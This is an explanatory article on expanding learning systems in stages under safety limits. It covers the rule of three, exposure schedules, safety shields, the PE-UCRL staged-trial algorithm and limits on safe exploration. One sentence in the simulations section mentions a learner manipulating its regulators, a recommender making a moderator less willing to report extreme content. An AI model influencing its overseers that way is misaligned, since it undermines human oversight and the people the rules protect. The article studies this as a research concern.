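# Scaling up learning systems in stages under safety limits

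## Why learning systems are tried on a small scale first

A learning system changes its behaviour in response to the data it gathers, including data from its own use. Nobody can predict everything it will do once it starts to learn, so developers and regulators usually try it on a small scale first and expand its use as evidence of safety accumulates. Medicine has long introduced new treatments this way, and much of the arithmetic below comes from medicine.

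A learning system has to explore, which means taking actions whose effects are uncertain in order to learn about them. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduces a set of simulated training environments, uses the example of a robot arm learning to assemble widgets in a factory. At the start, the arm may flail at random and could hit anyone working nearby. Recordings of other arms would help a little, but they only show the results of movements that were already tried. To find out whether a faster grip drops the part, this arm has to try it.

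The arm's policy is the rule it uses to choose a movement in each situation, and learning changes that rule. The factory probably already has a way of doing the job, perhaps a slow, fixed program that has been used for years. That program can serve as a baseline policy, a way of acting that the operators know is acceptably safe. Learning starts from this policy, and the system can return to it.

OpenAI suggests simple protections for the workers, such as a barrier around the arm or a switch that shuts it down when somebody comes too close. A shield provides similar protection in software by checking each proposed action or policy and blocking those that would break a safety limit. But OpenAI concedes that simple physical barriers will not always be possible for systems that work in a wider range of conditions. Operators can still limit exposure, which is the number of people, machines or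 situations that a new policy can affect. Fifty arms on a staffed line have a much larger exposure than one arm in a cage. A stage is a period in which exposure stays under a fixed limit. The system must pass a test, called a gate, before it moves to the next stage and exposure rises. For instance, it might have to complete 300 assembly cycles without an adverse event, which is a harmful outcome during the trial, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

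The arm's problem can be modelled as a Markov decision process, the standard framework in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of machine learning that studies trial and error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines the process by its states *s* (where the arm and the parts are), actions *a* (the movements open to the arm), transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) (the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*), and rewards, which score each step. "Markov" means that the chance of the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find a policy with a high expected total reward over time. A computer could work out the best policy without moving the arm if it had the transition probabilities. The learner doesn't have them, so it has to estimate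 them from occasions when action *a* was taken in state *s*. The model also covers only what its states describe, so it leaves out a worker whom the sensors miss.

Exploration can reduce performance as well as safety. The usual measure of the lost performance is regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of the policy it is compared with. If the fixed program assembles 60 widgets an hour and the learner manages 40, 50 and 58 in its first three hours, its regret is 20 + 10 + 2 = 32 widgets. Regret includes injuries only if the reward counts them. OpenAI favours treating safety separately from reward. In its approach, designers choose an acceptable collision rate before training begins, and training raises the penalty per collision until the policy meets that rate. With a fixed penalty, a policy that collides too often may still score highest if the reward per job is large enough.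 Somebody still has to check that the policy meets the chosen rate before many people are exposed to it.

### The usual order of stages

Bista describes a typical sequence. The new policy is first tested on recorded data, then stress-tested in a simulator, then tested in a replay through a digital twin (a simulator fitted to one real system). Next come shadow mode and a limited live release. Full release follows only once the operators have tested their monitoring and their procedure for returning to the old policy.

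Tests on recorded data work by reweighting. If the old policy took an action in one case in ten and the new policy would take it in four, counting each record of that action four times gives an estimate of how the new policy would have done. If the old policy never took the action, there are no records to reweight. The method also requires the old system to have logged the probability of each action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes YouTube logging these probabilities for its recommendations and then trying each new version on a small share of live traffic.

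Simulation fills some of that gap, because a simulated arm can flail without hurting anyone. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, noted that researchers at the time trained their systems mostly or entirely in simulation. They expected this to change because some things, such as human behaviour, are hard to simulate.

In shadow mode, the new policy receives live inputs and logs what it would have done, while the existing controller stays in control. This tests the policy with real inputs and timing before any of its actions are carried out. In an experiment on software upgrades for embodied agents (programs that control a body such as a robot's), *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that sandbox testing, meaning tests in isolation, found 60% of the detected faults and shadow mode found the other 40%. Sandbox tests missed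 one class of fault, unstable retrying, which showed up only under live timing. These proportions come from one case study, but they are a fair reason to treat shadow mode as a separate stage.

Shadow mode shows only how the world responds to the old controller, and more logging does not fix this. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a closely related problem with safety monitors in cars. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome does not establish that braking was necessary, so an analyst has to simulate what would have happened without it. The same problem arises in shadow mode whenever the old and new policies disagree, and operators most want to know about those cases.

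At some point the new policy has to act on live cases. In a canary release, it handles a small share of them under guardrails, and the operators are ready to restore the baseline policy. An A/B test also routes a share of live cases through the new policy, to compare it with the old one. Once the new policy handles live cases, it can cause harm, and choosing the size of its share becomes a statistical problem.

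### How much a clean stage proves

If the live share produces no adverse event in *n* exposures, dividing events by exposures gives an estimated rate of zero, which is too optimistic. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They reminded these surgeons of a formula now known as the rule of three, which they credit to Hanley. After *n* cases without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event rate is about 3/*n*, for *n* above 30.

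The derivation takes two lines. If the true event rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give this exact form for any error level, not just 0.05. The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3.

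| Clean exposures *n* | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three, 3/*n* | Largest next stage with at most 3 expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 4 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 31 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 301 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3,005 |

A small stage in which no harm occurs therefore rules out only high rates of harm. Carter and Woolson give the example of hearing loss from the cancer drug cisplatin, which affects up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients take an added protective treatment and all keep their hearing, one can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. But a harm that affects one person in a hundred would appear in a group of seven only about 7% of the time.

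### How fast exposure may grow

The last column of the table uses the bound to limit how fast exposure can grow. Suppose the people in charge will accept at most 3 expected harms in the next stage, even if the true rate equals the upper bound. After *N* total exposures without harm, a next stage of size *m* has at most *m* × 3/*N* expected harms, which stays at or below 3 if *m* ≤ *N*. The next stage can therefore be as large as all the previous stages combined, so total exposure can roughly double each time, from 30 to 60, 120, 240, and past 30,000 after ten doublings.

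Three expected harms is a generous allowance. With a tolerance of *h* harms, the total can grow by a factor of 1 + *h*/3 per stage. A thousandfold increase therefore takes ten stages with *h* = 3, about 24 with *h* = 1, and about 73 with *h* = 0.3.

Doubling the total number of cases at each stage gives operators early warning of harm. A stage of 30 cases would almost never reveal that a policy harms one case in 1,000. If the operators go straight from 30 cases to 30,000, they should expect about 30 harms, perhaps before anyone has read the results. If they double the total instead, there is a 2% chance that it reaches 3,840 without an event, and they should expect fewer than four harms up to that point. One event need not end the trial. A single event in 300 exposures raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the same tolerance then allows a next stage of about 190.

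The tolerance *h* and the 95% are regulatory constraints, which are limits on risk or conduct that a society or institution has chosen and can change. The time an injury takes to appear is a physical constraint, a fact about the world that limits what can happen regardless of what anyone decides.

Some systems must meet a stricter standard than "few harms". *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) requires high confidence that the next period of operation will bring no mishap at all. In its model, the length of that period is a multiple of past mishap-free operation. The multiple depends on the confidence required and on how strongly the assessors believed, before any operation, that the system had no dangerous fault. For 95% confidence, a next period as long as the past one requires a prior belief of 82%, and one five times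 as long requires 92%. A period a hundred times as long requires about 95%, so the mishap-free record adds almost nothing. A single mishap invalidates the argument, because it rests on the system being free of faults.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the idea to aircraft. An airliner type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in its lifetime, but perhaps only a thousand test flights before certification. Those test flights cannot support a forecast for the whole lifetime, though they may support one for a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without failures, they support a forecast for the next six months with a larger fleet.

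When a fleet grows, the same evidence also covers less calendar time. With *k* = 1 and a fleet of constant size, one clean year covers one more year. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate from the start, total operation grows with the square of time. Bishop and colleagues' formula, √(*k* + 1) − 1, then gives only 0.41 of a year, or about five months.

### What the sum assumes

The rule of three treats exposures as independent, but repeated uses on one person, or fifty robot arms running the same software in the same building, will often fail together. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reports no treatment-related adverse events in three dental trials, where many children received the varnish several times. With no events, the correlation between one child's outcomes could not be estimated, so the paper gives the upper bound for correlations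 of 0, 0.5 and 1. For example, if 300 exposures consist of 75 people with four each, the usual correction leaves 300 effective cases at a correlation of 0, 120 at 0.5 and 75 at 1, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.5% to 4%.

The calculation also assumes that harm appears before the stage ends and that somebody notices it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, advises readers of a "zero events" report to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse effects and how long they followed the patients. Watching a thousand people for a week gives no evidence about an injury that takes a year to appear, and doubling the number every week would put far more people at risk before anyone noticed the first case.

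The next stage must draw on the same population as the last. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting winter operation from summer operation. They add that small stages are especially prone to this error, because a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where the later fleet will run. Early users may also differ from later ones, since they tend to be the people who are easiest to reach.

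The last assumption is that the policy doesn't change, but a learning system is designed to change its policy. Evidence from a stage applies to the policy that ran during that stage. Suppose the arm completes 300 clean cycles but updates its policy after every 30. The version that goes through the gate has at most 30 clean cycles of its own, so its upper bound is at best 9.5%, not 1%. If the policy updates again before the next stage, the new version starts that stage with no clean cycles of its own.

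Operators can freeze the policy during each stage and let it learn only between gates. The count is then valid within a stage, but it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies after the update. Bishop and colleagues would count all of it if the developer can convincingly demonstrate that the change did not reduce safety, which is hard to do for a policy that has just been retrained. Some theorems on safe learning are meant to bound the risk of every policy the learner may pass through, but they require assumptions of their own.

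Without such a demonstration, only part of the evidence carries over. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) worked out one case, for a driverless car that moves from winter to summer conditions. Although their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as only about 120 summer ones. The car's software stayed the same, and they leave software changes to future work. The discount would differ from case to case, but it limits how fast the stages can grow. If a fraction *w* of the evidence survives each update, then *N* clean exposures followed by a clean stage of the same size leave 2*wN* for the new policy, and the next stage can be larger than the last only when *w* is more than one half. At 12%, the next stage would have to shrink to about a quarter of the last one's size.

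## A mathematical model of experiments that grow under regulation

When the evidence about a policy consists of clean runs of the whole policy, retraining makes much of it useless. A learner can keep more of its evidence by recording what each action did in each state, because a new policy mostly recombines actions that earlier policies took. In *Pilot Experimentation for Safe Exploration and Side-Effects Avoidance*, Åslund and Lomuscio (2024) applied this idea to a mathematical model of staged trials. Their algorithm starts from a safe baseline policy and moves people to a better one only as fast as a fixed safety rule allows. They proved that it satisfies the rule with high probability while it learns. Under stronger assumptions, it also ends up performing almost as well as the best safe policy.

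### Cells, regulators and rules

The model is a Markov decision process divided into *n* cells. A cell can represent a patient in a drug trial, a plot in an agricultural experiment or a user of a recommender system. Each cell *i* has its own state *s*ᵢ and action *a*ᵢ, so the system's state is a list of *n* cell states. Cells belong to classes, such as children, pregnant patients or people who have consented to take part.

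Some cells contain regulators. A regulator may report that a cell's state is safe or unsafe, or it may stay silent, which tells the learner nothing about that state. The regulator may be a drug agency, or a single moderator who also uses the platform. Many methods for safe reinforcement learning require the designer to list the unsafe states in advance. In this model, the developer knows the possible states and actions and their rewards, but not the transition probabilities or which states the regulators will object to. The model therefore covers harms that nobody foresaw, as long as a regulator recognises them when they occur.

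The developer can also rely on two physical constraints. One is that the cells are independent:

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = P#(*s′*₁ | *s*₁, *a*₁) × … × P#(*s′*ₙ | *s*ₙ, *a*ₙ).

Under this model, what happens to a patient depends only on that patient's own state and treatment. The same function P# governs every cell, so any difference in how patients respond has to appear in their states. If kidney disease makes a drug toxic but the recorded state leaves it out, the learner will pool evidence from patients who aren't comparable. Users of a recommender system also influence one another, which breaks the independence assumption.

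The other physical constraint is that if one regulator reports a state as safe, no other reports it as unsafe. Åslund and Lomuscio acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but they rely on it because it lets a single report settle whether a state is safe.

Learning starts from a baseline policy that never leads to a state the regulators would report as unsafe. In medicine, the baseline policy could be the standard treatment.

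The regulatory constraints follow the pattern of clinical trials, where investigators may enrol three people first, wait for adverse events and exclude groups such as pregnant patients. A constraint has this form:

the probability that at least *j* cells of class *g* are unsafe within *τ* steps is at most *q*.

If *g* is the class of pregnant patients, *j* is 1 and *q* is 0, the rule keeps every pregnant patient on treatments already known to be safe. If *g* covers everyone, *j* is 3, *q* is 0.05 and *τ* is 30 daily steps, the rule allows at most a 5% chance that three or more participants are in an unsafe state within those 30 days. Åslund and Lomuscio write such rules in a variant of probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for describing chance events over time, so that software can check whether a policy satisfies them. The learner must maximize its long-run average reward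 while obeying the rule at every step from the first.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm, PE-UCRL (for "pilot experimentation" and "upper confidence reinforcement learning"), alternates between acting and planning. While acting, it counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. Before planning, it builds a confidence set, which contains every model of the transition probabilities that is reasonably compatible with those counts. If a treatment cured 30 of 100 patients, the set includes models with cure rates somewhat above and below 30%, and this range narrows as more patients are treated.

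This part comes from UCRL2, an established learning algorithm that plans optimistically. It picks the model in the set that offers the highest reward and follows the best policy for that model. The policy earns that reward if the model is right, and otherwise generates data that eventually exclude the model from the set.

If applied directly to a trial with 50 patients, UCRL2 would treat each combination of the 50 patients' states as a separate situation and learn about each one from scratch. PE-UCRL instead pools evidence across cells, which all share the function P#, so 50 patients on the same treatment in the same state provide 50 observations of the same probabilities.

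When a regulator reports a state as unsafe, PE-UCRL removes transitions into that state from every model in the confidence set. This step, called pruning, stops the planner from pursuing any reward the unsafe state offers. The algorithm then replans immediately instead of waiting for the current period of acting to end.

Silence needs separate treatment. If regulators have never given a verdict on a state, the learner cannot tell whether it belongs in the plan, so PE-UCRL adds a bonus to the reward for visiting such states:

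√( 7 log(2|*S*||*A*|*t*/δ) / (2 max{1, *N*(*s*, *a*)}) ).

Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, *t* is the number of steps so far, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the learner has taken action *a* in state *s*, and δ is the accepted chance that the safety guarantee fails. Suppose there are 100 states and 4 actions, 1,000 steps have passed and δ is 0.05. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the bonus is about 7.6 after one visit and falls below 1 only after 59 visits. The bonus therefore steers the learner strongly towards states that nobody has judged, which would be reckless without a limit on how many people go there.

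The shield provides this limit. Planning produces a target policy, and the shield determines which cells receive it. It starts with the policies that the cells are already following and takes the cells in random order. For each cell, it does the following:

1. It replaces the cell's current policy with the target policy.
2. It runs a model checker, a program that calculates the probability that a system will break a formal rule, on all the cells together.
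3. It keeps the change if the rule holds for every model in the confidence set. Otherwise, it restores the cell's previous policy.

The algorithm therefore plans with the most favourable model in the confidence set and applies the shield's check with the least favourable model in the same set. An untried action can rank highest in planning and still fail the check.

The shield also holds some cells back at random. A cell that is still on the baseline policy and in its starting state stays on that policy with probability 1 the first time the shield considers it, 1/2 the second time, and 1/3 the third time. This changes which cells switch first. Åslund and Lomuscio include this rule because it speeds up convergence.

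### How one rule produces growing exposure

Nothing in this procedure specifies a schedule of stages. Exposure grows because the evidence changes while the rule stays the same.

Suppose the rule allows at most a 50% chance that anyone comes to harm within the waiting period. If the new policy harms a cell with probability at most *p*, and the shield switches *k* cells, the chance that nobody comes to harm is at least (1 − *p*)ᵏ, because the cells are independent. The shield can keep switching cells as long as

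1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ ≤ 0.5, which means *k* ≤ ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*).

The table's last column shows how much clean evidence would establish each value of *p*, using the exact 95% bound that the rule of three approximates.

| Highest harm rate the evidence allows, *p* | Cells the shield may switch, *k* | Clean exposures needed to establish *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 14 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 149 |
| 0.002 | 346 | 1,497 |

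If the true harm rate is 0.002 throughout, the chance that anyone is harmed is 0.6% with 3 cells, 6.6% with 34 and 50% with 346. The early stages are small because the learner can't yet distinguish a harm rate of 0.002 from 0.2.

The number of new cells is about 23% of the clean exposures so far, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.05 is 0.23. A 50% chance of at least one harm corresponds to about 0.69 expected harms, compared with the 3 at which total exposure could double at each stage. If each cell supplies one exposure per stage, total exposure grows by a factor of 1.23 per stage, and a thousandfold increase takes about 33 stages.

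In the model, one cell can supply many exposures because each outcome depends only on the recorded state and action. Three cells observed for 50 steps provide 150 exposures, enough to move from 3 cells to 34. In a real trial, observing the same three people 50 times each would count for much less, as repeated exposures generally do.

PE-UCRL itself would expand more slowly than the table suggests. The confidence sets of UCRL2 shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so lowering *p* tenfold takes about a hundred times as many observations, not ten times. The sets also have to cover every state and action at every moment of the trial, which makes them wider.

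This kind of rule can also prevent a trial from starting. If the confidence set still contains a model in which the new policy harms every cell, switching a single cell has a worst-case risk of 100%, and the shield must block it. Earlier evidence, perhaps from a simulator, could lower the worst-case risk. Otherwise, the regulator could set *j* to 2. One switched cell cannot put two cells in an unsafe state, so the shield could always allow one cell to switch to the new policy.

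### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem states that PE-UCRL satisfies the regulatory constraint with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes only independent cells, consistent regulators and a safe baseline policy. The guarantee holds because the true model lies inside the confidence set with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, any policy that passes the check for the worst model in the set also passes for the true one.

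In the guarantee, *q* is the risk of harm that the rule permits, and δ is the chance that misleading data cause the algorithm to exceed it. If *q* is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the algorithm keeps the risk to 50% or less. The shield checks the rule afresh from the current state, so the permitted risk renews. If ten successive waiting periods each carried the full 50% risk, the chance of getting through all ten without harm would be about one in a thousand. A regulator who cares about total harm would have to choose a much smaller *q* or a much longer *τ*.

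The convergence theorem concerns regret. Åslund and Lomuscio compare the learner with the best policy that remains after pruning, so the learner loses nothing by forgoing a reward that depends on unsafe states. The theorem adds several assumptions:

- Every action in every state has some chance of leading to a state that is not unsafe.
- The learner can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time.
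- The regulatory constraint leaves enough room to explore that, for every state, there is some time at which a regulator could report it as safe.
- The total reward rises whenever one cell's reward rises and no other cell's reward falls.
- For every state, some regulator can eventually report whether it is safe.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret after a long time *T* grows no faster than *D*|*S*|√(*T*|*A*|), apart from logarithmic factors. *D* is the expected time to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. Because this bound grows with the square root of time, the bound on average loss per step roughly halves when the trial runs four times as long. UCRL2 achieves the same rate without a shield, so the shield mainly slows the start.

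The assumption about travel between states excludes permanent harm, such as a patient's death, from the model. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had already pointed out that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. They noted that this assumption fails for any machine that can break. They describe a novice model helicopter pilot who spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, then quickly puts it down, and so explores only states from which it is easy to return.

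Some rules make learning impossible for any algorithm. Suppose there is only one cell and the rule forbids any chance of harm to it. The learner can find out whether a new action is safe only by trying it on that cell, which the rule forbids unless the action is already known to be safe. It therefore has to keep the baseline policy forever. If the baseline earns 0.6 per step and the best safe policy would earn 0.9, regret grows by 0.3 at every step. Adding cells would help only if the rule tolerated some risk to some of them. Åslund and Lomuscio conclude that a regret bound should refer to an algorithm together with its prior knowledge and rules, since no algorithm does well under every rule. Other impossibility results on safe learning do not depend on this model.

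Computation time is a more practical obstacle. Planning time is polynomial in |*S*|, but |*S*| counts the states of the whole system, so it grows exponentially with the number of cells. Three cells with five states each have 125 joint states, and ten such cells have almost ten million. A trial with 346 patients, each simply well or ill, has 2³⁴⁶ joint states, which is more than 10¹⁰⁴. The table above avoids this problem only because the modelled cells are identical and a formula replaces the model checker. The regret bound also contains |*S*|, so at this size it is too loose to be useful for any trial of realistic length. Åslund and Lomuscio leave approximate methods for larger systems to future work.

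### Simulations with a user, a child and a moderator

Åslund and Lomuscio tested PE-UCRL in two toy recommender systems with three cells: an ordinary user, a child and a moderator. Recommendations push people towards more extreme or less extreme views. The most extreme content brings the highest reward, and the moderator is most likely to report it as unsafe. Researchers disagree about whether real recommender systems cause much polarisation, and Åslund and Lomuscio made this assumption only for illustration.

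In the reset variant, every policy eventually returns the system to its starting state, as schools or established news outlets might counteract misinformation. In the deadlock variant, a person who reaches the most extreme state stays there permanently, so no algorithm can guarantee convergence. PE-UCRL had to keep the chance of any cell being unsafe two steps later at or below 50%.

The comparison covered four other methods:

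- Cellular UCRL pools evidence across cells but has neither pruning nor a shield.
- A method labelled "nation-like" updates its policy with probability 0.2 every 50 steps and has no formal guarantee.
- Attainable utility preservation, a method for avoiding side effects, adds a penalty based on ten randomly chosen auxiliary reward functions.
- AlwaysSafe forbids the agent to alter variables that the designer has marked as delicate, in this case the child's cell.

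The results are the reward and the fraction of cells in an unsafe state, whether or not the moderator reported them, each averaged over at least 20 runs. In the reset variant, PE-UCRL caused few side effects at first and fewer later, and it was the only method to converge to the best safe reward. Cellular UCRL and the nation-like method caused many side effects. Attainable utility preservation and AlwaysSafe kept side effects at an acceptable level but never came close to the best reward. In the deadlock variant, side effects under PE-UCRL stayed at an acceptable level but did not decline, while those under Cellular UCRL and the nation-like method approached the maximum.

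These results agree with the theorems, but they are weak evidence about real systems. Åslund and Lomuscio built both worlds to fit the model exactly, because existing test environments did not. With only three cells, exposure has almost no room to grow, so the simulations hardly test the gradual expansion the model was meant to describe. The methods also followed different safety rules, with AlwaysSafe protecting the child while PE-UCRL limited the risk to everyone. AlwaysSafe earned more than PE-UCRL in the early steps of the reset variant, so an operator with a short trial might well prefer it.

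The resets also helped PE-UCRL by giving it many chances to observe the same transitions. Åslund and Lomuscio suspect that adding Moldovan and Abbeel's preference for states the learner can return from would remove this dependence on resets, but they did not test it. They were also working on cases where regulators disagree or the learner manipulates them. Manipulation is a realistic concern because the moderator receives recommendations from the same system and could become less willing to report extreme content.

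### Shields that permit some risk

PE-UCRL depends on its shield for safety, and researchers have studied such shields in more general settings, usually with a single agent and a list of unsafe states. A shield with no tolerance for harm blocks every action that could later lead to an unsafe state, which often leaves very few actions to choose from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed a shield that compares each action with the safest one available. At a strictness of 0.5, for example, the shield allows an action if its risk of later harm is at most twice the lowest risk. In tests on Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, the shielded learner had fewer safety violations and needed far fewer episodes.

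This shield does not enforce a limit on total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, demonstrate the problem with a three-step process. The last step always carries a 10% risk of disaster. At each of the two earlier steps, the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% risk. The total risk is 10% with no risky actions, 19% with one and 27.1% with both. A limit of 20% therefore allows one risky action but not both. At each step, the risky action raises the remaining risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double, so a shield with strictness 0.5 permits both.

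A shield can avoid this error by tracking past risk, but another problem remains. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and an action that always causes disaster. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. When the agent is in the left room, the shield cannot tell what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield permits the disastrous action in both rooms, it fails to enforce the limit. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with the safe policy that takes the action only in that room. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can guarantee safety in every process and also leave every safe policy alone.

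Their alternative is to build up the set of permitted choices gradually, starting with only the safest actions. After each episode, the shield checks each choice it blocked and adds it if the enlarged set still meets the limit. PE-UCRL's shield adds cells in the same way. The order matters in both cases, because a less useful choice added early can use up the permitted risk and keep out a better one later.

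In a simulated delivery task with a 20% risk limit, a drone that ignored safety crashed with probability 24%. The zero-tolerance shield prevented all crashes but permitted only 21% of the drone's choices. A shield close to the 2020 design permitted every choice and left the risk at 24%. The gradually built shield permitted 54% of the choices and kept the risk at 16%. Heck and colleagues also found that the shield must not change during an episode. If it updates after every step, the combined behaviour can exceed the limit even though each version is safe by itself. Operators who freeze a policy between gates have a similar reason to freeze the shield.

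### Shields that learn their model

Heck and colleagues assume that the shield has the correct transition probabilities, which a system in a real trial does not have. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities from earlier samples by building a set of plausible models, and they require safety in the worst of them. Their shield also keeps a "violation budget", the remaining probability with which the agent is allowed to break the rule. Before each step, the agent assigns a budget to each state that might come next, and the average of these budgets may not exceed what it has left.

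In the example with two rooms, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, since the average is 0.5. It may then do anything in the left room but must act safely in the right one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits exactly the policies that are safe in every plausible model. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the agent commits in advance to how it will use its risk, which gives the shield the missing information. With high confidence, the guarantee carries over to the real system during and after learning.

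The guarantee requires earlier data, though, and these may contain little information about the actions a new policy would try. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses only records gathered under a baseline policy. It puts a margin of √(log(2/δ)/(2*N*)) around each estimated probability, where *N* is the number of times that action appears in that state in the records and δ is the error allowed for that estimate. With 1,000 trials without harm and an allowed error of 0.001, the margin is about 6%, whereas the exact calculation for a harmless run gives an upper bound of 0.7%. Galesloot and colleagues chose the wider margin for simplicity and note that tighter ones may be possible. In a staged trial under the rule of at most a 50% chance of any harm, a bound of 6% would allow 11 new cells and a bound of 0.7% would allow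 about 100.

Their shield also does not account for risks already taken, because tracking them would make the calculation much harder. At every state, it checks only whether the agent can still meet the limit from there on. It can therefore permit a sequence of risks that together exceed the limit, as in the three-step process. In tests on four benchmarks, it prevented unsafe policies in most but not all cases.

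A shield can also learn its model while the agent is acting. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield every 1,000 episodes as the estimates improve. They found that a cautious shield can block exploration permanently, because it treats untried actions as if they were dangerous, and the agent then never collects the data that could show they are safe. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. In two of the five test worlds, the agent missed better routes when it had to explore within the shield. Safety violations still occur during training, so the method reduces harm without guaranteeing a limit on it.

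The benefit can still be large. In a world where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99% of episodes without a shield, compared with about 4% with the learned shield. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the policy was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes but earned more than twice as much reward as with the learned shield.

Another test world has two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a small risk at each step. When Brorholt and colleagues set the shield to look 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the risky road, and 40% of its episodes ended in a safety violation. When the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and had no violations. For the same reason, the waiting time *τ* in a regulatory constraint must be at least as long as harm takes to develop.

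## Whether a system can be kept completely safe while it learns

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions that nobody has tried. One leads to high reward for ever (Heaven) and the other to low reward for ever (Hell), and the learner can't tell which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. If the learner picks the first action with probability *p*, it reaches Heaven with probability *p* when that action is the good one, and with probability 1 − *p* when the two are swapped. At least one of these probabilities is no more than one half, so whatever rule the learner follows, there is a case in which it ends up in Hell with probability at least one half. Learning from experience can't help, because the learner can find out which action is good only by choosing one, and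 it chooses only once.

If the learner had a third action known to be harmless, such as staying with a baseline policy, it could avoid Hell, but only by giving up Heaven. A staged trial would protect everyone except whoever tries the new action first. To protect everyone, the learner needs information that doesn't come from its own trials.

### Why a vanishing average risk is not enough

Most theorems about learning avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from every mistake. Some assume it returns to the start after each episode. Others, including the convergence theorem for PE-UCRL, assume it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious method is to compare the learner with a reference policy only in the states the learner reaches. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner stuck in a terrible state then counts as a success, because no policy could do better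 from there.

The usual target for regret has a similar weakness. Theorists normally ask for sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps *T*, so the average per step goes to zero. Suppose a learner runs a 1/*T* risk of catastrophe at each of *T* steps. The average risk goes to zero as *T* grows, but the chance of surviving the whole run is

(1 − 1/*T*)ᵀ,

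which is 34.9% for 10 steps, 36.6% for 100, and tends to 1/e, or about 37%. A risk of 1/√*T* per step also has a vanishing average, yet over 100 steps it leaves a survival chance of about one in 38,000. The total risk has to vanish, as it does when the risk per step is 1/*T*².

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies payoffs instead of adding them. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product is then the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, whether or not the risks at different steps are independent.

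The target is for the total extra risk to go to zero as *T*, the planned length of the run, grows. Accumulated risk never falls within a single run, so the algorithm sets its level of caution based on *T* and has to be more careful at each step when the planned run is longer.

### Learning from a mentor

At each step in the 2024 model, the learner sees a situation, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does that. It receives no other feedback. It never observes the payoff, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

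The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run minus the learner's chance. A learner with no regret is therefore only as safe as its mentor. The share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor for help should also go to zero, since otherwise the learner never becomes self-sufficient.

Asking is useful only if the answer in one situation also applies to others. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in situation *x*, and π is the mentor's policy, then

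|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*).

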